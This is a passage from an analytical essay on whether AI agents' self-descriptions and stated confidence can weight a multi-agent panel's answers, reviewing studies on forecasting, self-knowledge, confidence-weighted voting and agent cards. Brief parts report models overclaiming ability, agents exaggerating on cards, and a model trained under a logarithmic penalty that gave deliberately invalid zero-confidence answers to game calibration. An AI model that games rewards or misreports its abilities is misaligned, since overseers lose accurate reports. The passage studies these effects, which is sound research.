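These percentages may understate how many rationales list a way to be wrong, because a pre-mortem counted only if it ranked among a rationale's three most prominent habits. In the frontier models' rationales, searching for information nearly always took one of those three places. Excluding that habit, pre-mortems filled 14% of the remaining places for FutureSearch's forecaster and 5% for Opus 4.6, which reduces the gap from fourfold to threefold.

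Some of the remaining gap is due to format. FutureSearch's forecaster follows a fixed structure with a section for the strongest arguments on each side, so its rationales always include something like a pre-mortem. The scoring model also scored its own rationales, though it gave them the lowest rate.

The link with accuracy is only a correlation, and FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* acknowledges that its cause is unknown. Liptay and colleagues list methods for improving accuracy that include averaging several runs and correcting forecasts by past results, and either could explain the best forecaster's lead. Among the frontier models, GPT-5.4 emphasized pre-mortems more than Gemini did but forecast less accurately. FutureSearch reports that its system also leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010 in a later comparison, but it keeps the system's workings private, so outsiders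 cannot tell which part helps.

A prominent pre-mortem may also list the wrong risks. FutureSearch's forecaster was asked whether the US Congress would pass a temporary funding measure running beyond 21 November. It put the chance at 84% and listed three ways the forecast could be wrong, starting with a government shutdown that lasted through December. Congress passed the measure, so this case doesn't show whether the list named the right risks. Testing that would require many failed forecasts and a check of whether a listed event caused each failure.

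### Naming a risk without allowing for it

Expert human forecasters examined 130 of the Opus 4.6 agent's least accurate forecasts. They considered most of them high quality but found serious reasoning errors in 24. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes several cases in which the agent identified what would happen and then forecast against it.

One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters. It multiplied the two to get 1.34 million, but dismissed the ratio as unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. On another question, the agent noted that the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto if the United States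 sponsored one endorsing its own peace plan. It gave this outcome an 8% chance, and the Council adopted such a resolution in November.

FutureSearch calls this underconfidence because the agent trusted its analysis too little. The agent's stated probability did not reflect this doubt. An aggregator that saw only the numbers would have seen a confident forecast, because an 8% chance of yes is a 92% chance of no, which carries a log-odds weight of 2.44 for the wrong answer.

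These cases don't show how often the problem occurs. An event with a true probability of 8% happens about one time in twelve, so even a perfect forecaster's worst results would include risks it had named and rated unlikely. The New York case is better evidence of an error, because the agent's number contradicted its own calculation. An aggregator that reads rationales could look for such contradictions without asking the agent about its weaknesses.

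Other errors came from a weakness that the agent did not seem to notice. A Nigerian university union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said the next phase would be total. The agent relied heavily on that statement and put the chance of a nationwide strike lasting at least a week at 72% in one run and 75% in another. At the same press conference, the union had said it would meet later to decide what to do. FutureSearch's forecaster gave 30%, and no such strike took place. The experts read Opus's failures and found that it often misjudged whether leaders would do what they said. An aggregator could use the same method.

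### What agents believe about their own ability

An agent needs some idea of which model it is to describe its own weaknesses. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without a system prompt, the standing instructions that normally include this information. The models correctly identified their family but not their version or tier, such as the small Haiku or the larger Opus.

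They also estimated their own ability poorly. Variengien asked them to estimate their score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Recent models' estimates were too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave about the same estimate as the much weaker Haiku 5.5. A panel that weighted the two by these estimates would give them nearly equal weight.

Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test themselves. They barely changed their estimates, and most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come largely from text about earlier models rather than from their experience of solving hard problems in training. Variengien notes that these are quick experiments, and they don't establish the cause.

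A developer can put the model's name and benchmark scores in the system prompt. The agent may then describe itself more accurately, but an aggregator could read the same scores directly.

Some models mistake themselves for a competitor's product. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models identified themselves as a different model on at least one prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only on Chinese prompts. A model that mistakes itself for another may describe itself based on that model's reputation, though a wrong name doesn't prove that the rest of the self-description is wrong.

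The Stochastic Parrot's *The Self-Assessment* (2026) comes closest to testing general self-descriptions against results from the same models. The site asked 23 models to describe their strengths and shortcomings and to rate themselves. Across 21 models, self-rated resistance to pressure had a rank correlation of 0.33 with measured resistance, which could easily be chance in a group that small. For resistance to made-up citations, the correlation was −0.09. Mistral Medium 3.5 rated itself 9 out of 10 for resisting pressure but gave in to it in 17 of 58 cases. This evidence is weak because AI systems run the site and another model judged the results, but it agrees with the questionnaire studies by Contreras and by Taubenfeld and colleagues, which found that self-ratings mostly failed to rank models correctly.

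#### Predicted and measured success

Models tend to overestimate their own ability on specific tasks. In *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on such work, all did so on command-line tasks. The table compares the average of five estimates per task with results from up to 32 attempts. Models made each estimate from the instructions alone. The figures are approximate.

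| Model | Predicted success, easier set | Measured success, easier set | Predicted success, harder set | Measured success, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

The models' estimates correctly put GLM-5.2 first but greatly understate its lead. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 succeeded 31 percentage points more often than Qwen3.5-9B, but their predictions differed by only 6 points. The estimates put the two small models in the wrong order on both sets. Extra training made Tmax-9B better than the model it came from, but Tmax-9B predicted slightly less success than that model did.

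Averages also hide blind spots on single tasks. For a task about authentication over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B failed in all 32. An aggregator would have had no warning of this from Qwen3.5-9B's estimate. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B's estimate was a useful warning: it predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts. But when the model reviewed those attempts afterwards, it scored 31 of them as successes.

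These results are consistent with Variengien's, because a model can wrongly identify itself as an older, weaker one and still overestimate how well it will do on a particular task. An aggregator therefore cannot correct every self-report in the same direction.

### Claims to know and not to know

A model's knowledge cutoff is one of the few limits that developers routinely publish, and models often state it themselves. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such claims in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* because they matter in finance, where an analyst who tests a model's forecasts on past events needs to know whether the model was trained on the outcomes.

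The researchers collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. In one version of each question, the model had to choose the right value, usually from four options. Another version also made the model say whether it knew the answer. Every value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model did not know it and was guessing.

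The researchers measured accuracy on only 1,340 of the facts. These were the 1,007 share prices and economic figures that a model could not get right just by repeating the previous month's value, and all 333 interest-rate decisions. Rates stayed unchanged in 78% of those decisions, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and no change equal weight. A model that always answered "unchanged" would therefore score only one third on them. Guessing would score about 27% across all 1,340 facts. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.27(1 − k). The third column of the table gives the value of k estimated from the accuracy.

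| Model | Correct | Estimated share known | Claims to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 14% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 12% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

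Qian and colleagues conclude that most frontier models know more than they claim. This is clear for GPT-5, but less so for DeepSeek and GPT-4o. The reported claim rates cover all 2,226 facts, but accuracy was measured on only 1,340 of them. On those 1,340, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%, DeepSeek about 36% and GPT-4o about 29%. DeepSeek and GPT-4o therefore claimed about as much as they knew, after adjusting for guessing, while Llama and the two Qwen models claimed to know far more than they did.

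GPT-5's underconfidence was greatest for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the answers. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct figure of $55.51 from a list. Perhaps it could not have produced that number without the list, which would make the denial reasonable as a statement about recall, but still a poor guide to whether the chosen answer is right.

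Each model's claims about which facts it knows help predict whether it will be right. GPT-4o was right on 83% of the facts it claimed to know and 34% of the rest, a gap of 49 points. When the researchers compared facts from the same period, the gap was still 39 points for GPT-4o but only 8 for DeepSeek.

Models' claims about what they know are misleading when compared across models. The two models that claimed to know the most facts actually knew the fewest. GPT-5 was right more often on facts it said it didn't know (61%) than Llama was on facts it said it knew (58%), although the two figures cover different facts. An aggregator that discounted every "I don't know" would favour the worse answer. It could avoid this mistake by using each model's record to estimate how accurate the model is when it says it knows a fact and when it says it doesn't.

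Stated knowledge dates have similar problems. Llama's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge up to early 2023, and its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. For GPT-5, however, all three dates fell in the third quarter of 2024. The estimates depend partly on the threshold the researchers chose. A different threshold widened the gap between GPT-4o's knowledge and its claims from one quarter to six.

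The wording of a prompt can also change how much a model claims to know, with little effect on its accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event, the share of outcomes it claimed to already know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

Training can improve a model's judgement of what it knows, but perhaps not where blind spots matter most. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual questions before answering them. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but in other subjects they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. In those subjects, a model that reliably gave the same wrong answer would therefore predict that it was right, and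 its report would miss that blind spot.

### Acting on a limit

A model can repeat general statements about the limits of AI without using them in its decisions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes two games that test models' self-knowledge through their behaviour. The games are adapted from experiments on animals, which cannot describe their uncertainty but can decline a trial.

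In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. If it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, it should pass those questions to the teammate and answer the rest. A model can state a limit without acting on it, for example by admitting that it is weak on obscure facts but still answering questions about them. Another model might delegate well without ever mentioning the limit.

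The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model is given a question it has answered before and told whether it was right, but not what it answered. If it was wrong, it should choose a different answer, which requires it to work out what its first answer was.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a forum post on game-based tests of this kind, reports that models tended to behave overconfidently on reasoning questions, especially when they had to write a short answer instead of choosing from a list. The post suggests that a list of options may help a model recognise that it doesn't know the answer.

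Acting on a self-assessment doesn't help if the assessment is wrong, as Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment showed.

For a panel, delegation has a practical advantage over a list of weaknesses, because an agent that passes on a question sets its own weight to zero for that question, and nobody has to decide how much a phrase like "may miss timing flaws" should count. But good delegation doesn't prove that an agent knows how its own weaknesses differ from those of other models. If every agent passes on the questions that look hard to any model, the panel loses all its votes on those questions, and the passes don't show which agent to trust.

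### Weaknesses that every agent shares

Even an honest list of weaknesses may not help to choose between agents. *Blind Spots* also sorted failed attempts by cause, with GPT-5 as the judge. For every model, the most frequent problems included repeating steps, disobeying the task's instructions and checking the work inadequately. The small models did these things more often but failed in the same ways. All three models could truthfully list the same weaknesses, and the useful difference would be how often each one occurs, which the list would not show.

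Weights cannot remove an error that all the agents share. Suppose each agent's forecast differs from the best possible forecast by a shared error s and an individual error eᵢ. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the error of the weighted average is

w₁(s + e₁) + w₂(s + e₂) + … + wₙ(s + eₙ) = s + (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ).

The agents' individual errors can cancel, but their shared bias, s, stays the same whatever the weights. If s is 10 percentage points and the individual errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 22 points for one agent, 14 for an equally weighted panel of four, and 10 for a panel of a hundred. Adding more agents with the same bias cannot bring the typical error below 10 points.

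Liptay and colleagues found both effects. The plain average of four frontier agents had a Brier score of 0.125, better than the best single agent's 0.130, so some of their errors canceled. They also ran the Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 questions that an earlier model had found difficult. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Any weighted average of those eight would also be on the wrong side, unless some weights were negative.

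Those were repeated runs of one agent, so they are weak evidence of how often different agents fail together. Some of the 89 may not have been mistakes, because the stored pages may have lacked the crucial information or an unlikely event may have happened. But different models do share many errors. For example, the coding agents agreed on the wrong prediction for most of their tasks.

If all the agents on a panel report the same weakness and the aggregator reduces their weights by the same proportion, the winning answer stays the same. The aggregator could correct a shared bias if it knew the bias's size and direction, but it would have to learn those from past results. It can still use the agents' reports to decide when to distrust the whole panel and bring in a person, a test or some other source without that weakness.

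## One model's repeated answers weighted by confidence

Stated confidence is hard to compare between models because they use the scale differently. Among the coding agents, for example, the most confident model solved the fewest tasks. This problem doesn't arise when every answer comes from one model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers the same question 16 times may give several different answers. Developers often take a majority vote of these answers, a method called self-consistency. If the model also states its confidence each time, a weighted vote can add up the confidence stated for each answer.

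*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) illustrates how weighting answers by confidence could reduce the number of samples needed. If a model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If right answers have twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten samples are enough. With nine samples, for instance, four right answers outweigh five wrong ones, and at least four are right 90% of the time.

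This calculation assumes that each sample has an independent 60% chance of being right. A model that always gets the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong stays at 60% accuracy no matter how many samples it gives or how they are weighted.

### Sixteen answers from a small model

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested weighted voting with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They used eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar and recognising paraphrases, and collected 16 answers per question in each of three settings.

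| What the model gave | Weight of each answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 73.1% |
| Answer and a confidence level | 3 for very confident, 2 for moderately confident, 1 for uncertain | 75.3% |
| Answer and a score from 0 to 10 | The score | 78.3% |

Scores probably did better than levels because they varied more. Their entropy, a measure of spread, was 1.69, compared with 0.44 for the levels. Suppose nine samples give answer X with a score of 6 and seven give Y with a score of 8. Y wins by 56 to 54. If all 16 answers instead have the level "very confident", each has a weight of 3 and X wins by 27 to 21, the same winner as in a majority vote.

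This weighting mostly affects close votes. If every confidence score is between 6 and 10, an answer needs at least seven of the 16 samples to beat a single rival.

Some of the improvement may have come from asking the model to state its confidence, which was not done in the answer-only setting and could change the answers themselves. Counting the scored answers equally would have separated this effect from the effect of weighting. In their main study of 30 open models, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the request for confidence did not change accuracy, which makes this explanation less likely. But that study did not include GPT-4.1 nano, and the researchers present the voting experiment only as an illustration.

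The scale of the confidence scores also matters when all the answers come from a single model. In the main study, adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the models' stated confidence. If every score in the example rose by two points, X would beat Y by 72 to 70, even though the order of the scores would stay the same.

### Two copies of a search agent

Repeated attempts at a long task are expensive, so a panel may have only a few. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in parallel on BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions that Li and colleagues also used. The copies could read each other's notes. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly under four rules for choosing the final answer, at five limits on the amount of text available to the note-sharing system.

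| Text limit (tokens) | Most confident agent | Weighted vote | Majority vote | Fewest tool calls | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| 32,000 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 60.0 |
| 64,000 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 42.5 | 44.5 | 52.0 |
| 96,000 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 41.5 | 38.0 | 47.0 |
| 128,000 | 36.0 | 36.5 | 39.0 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

At four of the five limits, choosing the more confident agent beat choosing the one that made fewer tool calls, by 2.5 to 9.5 points. This suggests that stated confidence contains some information about which of two disagreeing attempts is right.

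However, the figures are inconsistent with the stated rules. Hu and colleagues break tied votes by confidence, so with two agents, the first three rules should choose the same answer unless both agents are equally confident. Yet the weighted vote beat the majority vote by 8 points at the 64,000 limit. At 96,000, the most confident agent was right on 47.5% of questions, but only 47.0% of questions had a correct answer from any agent, which is impossible if both figures describe the same answers. The figures may come from separate runs or separate grading. The unexplained differences are almost as large as the apparent benefit of confidence.

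Sharing notes can also spread a mistake and the confidence that goes with it. A team of three agents had to identify a historic site that met eight conditions. According to their shared notes, a Texas prison building failed several of the conditions but was the only match found for a clue about someone's father. An agent that read these notes treated the failures as near misses and gave the prison as its answer with 65% confidence, but the correct answer was Fort Henry.

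### Calibration does not rank a question's answers

A weighted vote depends on how confidence varies between answers to the same question. Measures that pool many questions don't show this, whether the answers come from one model or a panel of different agents.

Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, the model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence. On hard questions, it is right 40% of the time and always states 40% confidence. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is a respectable 0.77. But all sampled answers to a given question have the same weight, so a weighted vote always gives the same result as a majority vote.

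Another model is equally accurate, but its confidence on hard questions varies. It states 0.7 for half its samples and is right on 70% of those, and states 0.1 for the other half and is right on 10%. This model is also perfectly calibrated. The table shows how the two models might vote on a hard question when three samples give the wrong answer, X, and two give the right answer, Y.

| Confidence on hard questions | Three samples for X | Two samples for Y | Total for X | Total for Y | Chosen answer |
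|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.4 each | 0.4 each | 1.2 | 0.8 | X (wrong) |
| Varying | 0.1 each | 0.7 each | 0.3 | 1.4 | Y (right) |

AUROC computed only among samples of the same hard question is 0.5 when confidence is constant and 0.81 when it varies, and recalibration cannot remove this difference.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, compared weighted and majority voting after training copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. GRPO is ordinary reinforcement learning, here rewarding only correct answers. RLCR also scores the model's stated confidence. RLCM, the researchers' own method, uses a probe, a small network that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. RLCM rewards a wider gap in confidence between partial solutions that tend to lead to the right answer and those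 that don't.

| Training | Source of confidence | One sample | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Change from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | Probe | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 | +0.015 |
| GRPO | Probe | 0.629 | 0.719 | 0.723 | +0.004 |
| RLCR | Stated in words | 0.589 | 0.683 | 0.675 | −0.008 |

Majority voting raised accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and weighting added at most 1.5 more. Weighting by stated confidence, the only self-report in this comparison, made the vote slightly less accurate. Differences this small may be partly due to chance, but there is little sign of a large benefit from stated confidence.

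Wang and colleagues attribute the results to the difference between calibration on average and ranking samples within a question. They report that RLCR's stated confidence clusters at a few values, mostly near zero and some around 0.5, so it hardly separates one sample from another. RLCM helped most on hard mathematics problems, where samples disagreed more often.

The explanation is plausible, but RLCR is not a clear example of it. RLCR was also poorly calibrated in these tests, with an ECE of 0.19 on mathematics. In addition, the clustered values average only 0.23, while the calibration results imply that the model's average confidence was at least 0.58 on every benchmark, so the two sets of figures cannot come from the same answers.

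### Rewards for accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to admit doubt. A wrong guess earns nothing, the same as an admission of ignorance, and a lucky guess earns the full reward. Damani et al. (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR to change this. The model states a confidence q with its answer and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty, (q − c)², is the Brier score for a single answer.

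If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other ways of scoring confidence can undermine the second incentive. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a simple prediction task in which a model trained with a logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. This made its calibration almost perfect, even though its accuracy was zero. With the squared penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The formulas give an honest attempt at that accuracy an expected reward of about −0.30 under the logarithmic penalty, so the model does better by giving a deliberately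 wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Under the squared penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.12 on average.

Damani et al. report that RLCR greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions not used in training. They also report that weighting votes by the model's stated confidence improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues found neither benefit when they trained with RLCR on mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, their model was right 38% of the time and its confidence was 56 points too high. These conflicting results suggest that the benefits depend on the starting model or the training data, so a developer would have to test each trained model before using its confidence as a weight.

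The squared penalty does reward ranking attempts within a question. In the example with hard questions, the average penalty is 0.24 for the model with constant confidence and 0.15 for the model whose confidence varies. But a model can get the lower penalty only if it can distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones.

Having the model compare several answers side by side can make this easier. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR so that a model lists several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. In a medical example, the model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

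On the medical questions, where several diagnoses could count as correct, a list of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with standard RLCR. The list also used fewer than half as many tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the standard model. On short programming tasks, the list's first answer was correct more often, at 48% compared with 27%. Listing alternatives can replace some repeated sampling, but it may reduce accuracy when the user needs one answer.

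Better-calibrated confidence can also help a developer decide when to check the majority answer, even if it isn't used to choose that answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the majority answer and averages the confidence of the samples that support it. A training method called CalibSFT reduced the expected calibration error of this average from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones.

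### Which tasks will fail, and which attempts

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tests whether training can teach an agent which of its several attempts at a task to trust. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, did household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. It made six attempts at each training task and stated its confidence at every step. The training scored each statement by whether that attempt eventually succeeded.

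The study separates the ability to recognise which tasks the agent will complete from the ability to recognise which attempts at the same task will succeed. An ordinary AUROC combines the two, but only the second can improve a choice among repeated attempts. The table gives AUROC for the first three steps, with the range across four versions of the reward.

| Comparison | Before training | After training |
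|---|---|---|
| All attempts together | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Different tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The improvement came mainly from recognising which tasks would fail. When the researcher compared the same tasks before and after training, the agent was no better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. But each comparison could use only the 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

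The training method helps explain this pattern. When all six attempts at a task fail, every confidence statement receives the same label, and the agent learns to be less confident about the whole task. In one check before training, the agent stated a confidence of 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first-step confidence helped distinguish tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, but was no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

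Calibration improved much more. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, largely because the agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to its 20% success rate. This helps in deciding when to call in a person, but not in choosing between attempts.

Results were more encouraging in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. Training raised the AUROC for attempts at the same task by 0.07 (interval 0.01 to 0.13) over the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full length of the attempts.

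Li and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence rose near the end of an attempt in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark they tested. A confidence-weighted vote between a finished attempt and an unfinished one may therefore favour the finished one, whatever its quality.

### Errors that a model makes every time

Confidence training could still help if it taught models to notice their own persistent mistakes. But as Yax and colleagues found, trained confidence follows accuracy only on questions close to the training data. Elsewhere it follows consistency, which they define as

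consistency = 1 − H/ln(M).

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model always chooses the same one.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, because the formula does not include the correct answer. Its accuracy on that question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

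On the medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated with consistency at 0.94 and with accuracy at 0.81. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions.

On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test problems closely resembled the training problems, so the model could learn how well it did on each type. When Yax and colleagues gave medical and general science questions to models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence followed consistency instead.

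Consistency is easier to apply to new subjects because a model can detect how strongly it favours an answer without being told whether that answer is true. Yax and colleagues point out that training text contains false statements, and a model may favour a false answer as strongly as a true one. Feedback on similar questions can reveal the mistake, as it did in arithmetic, but without such feedback the model can use only how strongly it favours each answer.

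Confidence that tracks how consistently a model answers a question adds almost nothing to a vote among that model's samples. All samples for a question share the same consistency value, and the vote count already shows how consistent the answers are. In this experiment, an added output layer also produced the confidence score before the model answered, so the score could not depend on which answer a sample gave.

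In the four-option example, a model that favours the wrong option has a 15% chance of giving the right one at least once in 16 samples. If one sample is right and the other 15 all give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins only if its weight is more than 15 times the average weight of those 15.

The confidence a model states with its answer may be a better sign of correctness than agreement among its repeated answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better (AUROC of 0.96 and 0.94) than agreement with three further samples did (0.77 and 0.79). All three further samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These figures are imprecise because there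 were so few errors, but they suggest that stated confidence can help identify errors that repeated sampling misses.

The warning is somewhat unstable. When Meyer and colleagues asked again for confidence in the same answers, using equivalent wording, the confidence score crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of the answers. Even if the warning were reliable, changing the weights could not correct an error that all the answers share.

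## A language model reads the self-descriptions and does the weighting

A weighted vote needs a numerical weight for every answer, but most of what agents report about themselves is text. Some developers therefore let a language model, rather than a formula, decide how much a claim of expertise counts. The model may act as an orchestrator, which reads descriptions of the available agents and passes each task to one of them, giving that agent all the weight. Alternatively, the agents discuss the question, and each decides how far to move towards the others' answers.

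### What an agent card contains

The Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different organisations find and call one another. Each provider publishes an agent card, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as "a self-describing manifest for an agent". *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in version 1.0 of the card, eight of them compulsory. The table shows how the compulsory fields might look for agent B from the payment-software panel.

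| Field | Possible content for agent B |
|---|---|
| Name | Payment Code Reviewer |
| Description | Finds security holes in payment software |
| Skills | Security review: compares a code change with known attacks |
| Capabilities | Can send partial results while it works |
| Version | 2.1 |
| Interfaces | The address and protocol for sending it a task |
| Input and output formats (two fields) | Text in, text out |

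The "capabilities" field covers technical features, not how well the agent does its job. The optional fields include the provider's identity, login requirements and a digital signature. No field is reserved for error rates or known weaknesses, though a provider can mention them in the description. The standard gives no guidance on judging whether a card deserves trust, beyond checking its format.

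An orchestrator downloads the cards from a list of addresses and puts their free text into its model's prompt. The model then decides which agent to call, normally without human review. A signature can show who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims. In *OpenAgenet*, a design for finding and verifying agents, Xu (2026) also warns that a description alone does not establish that an agent is fit for a task.

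Providers that want their agents chosen have a reason to exaggerate, and an orchestrator that treats "industry-leading" as evidence rewards them for it. How often this happens is unclear because public cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards.

In *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in company systems, agents bid for tasks and rate their own ability as low, medium or high. *EAIR* converts these ratings to 0.33, 0.66 and 1.00, subtracts the score the same model achieves when working alone, and counts a positive difference as overclaiming. This conversion is harsh, because an agent that rates itself "high" overclaims unless its score is perfect. When agents competed, the generalist among them used more assertive wording in 12 of 30 episodes and less assertive wording in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *EAIR*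 argues for assigning tasks by independently assessed expertise.

### Choosing an agent by its description

Even an honest card can mislead an orchestrator if it is vague. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee whose office badge has stopped working. The office agent's card covers desks, meeting rooms and office spaces, and the technical support agent's card covers computer malfunctions and problems with company systems. Neither card mentions badges. In many companies the office agent is the right choice, but "doesn't work" sounds like a technical fault, so the orchestrator tends to choose technical support.

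A provider could add badges to the card but can't anticipate every request. Longer cards also take more processing and can overlap more, which makes the agents harder to tell apart.

Trombino and colleagues tested the effect of better cards with seven agents, one per company department. Each agent had its own policy documents and 20 test questions. The short cards were generic descriptions of about 120 characters, while the long ones summarised the agent's actual documents in about 1,000. In a second design, an orchestrator that was unsure after reading the cards asked all the agents whether they could answer. Each agent searched its documents and returned a brief signal such as "OK".

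| Share of 140 questions sent to the right agent | Short generic cards | Long cards based on the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator reads the cards | 43.6% | 68.6% |
| Orchestrator also asks the agents when unsure | 87.1% | 95.0% |

Choosing at random would have been right 14% of the time, so even the short cards were useful. But asking agents about the question at hand helped much more than improving their standing descriptions. This supports self-reports, at least when an agent can check something before it replies. Asking the agents also made the test slower: with short cards, it took 567 seconds instead of 106.

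The result is less informative about weighting competing answers, because exactly one agent had the right documents for each question and an agent only had to recognise whether its documents covered the topic. Three code reviewers could all truthfully reply "OK" to the payment-software question and still differ in how often they are right. Trombino and colleagues also assumed that the agents cooperate, and they note that a badly configured or hostile agent could misreport what it can do.

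### Adding measured performance

A system can replace a provider's description with a summary of the agent's work. In *FlyRoute* (2026), each agent starts with the text that its provider supplied at registration. A language model later writes a new profile from requests that the agent handled successfully, and the orchestrator also receives past successes that resemble the current request. The new profile has better support than the provider's description, but it omits failures, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of database tasks and one that succeeds on 40% could end up with similar profiles.

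In *The Trinity*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of information improve a router's choice of harness, the program around a model that manages its memory, planning and use of tools. All the harnesses ran the same model, Claude Opus 5. The table gives average scores on benchmarks that the researchers had not used to develop the harnesses. The last column shows how much of the gap between random and ideal choice each router closed.

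| Information available to the router | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
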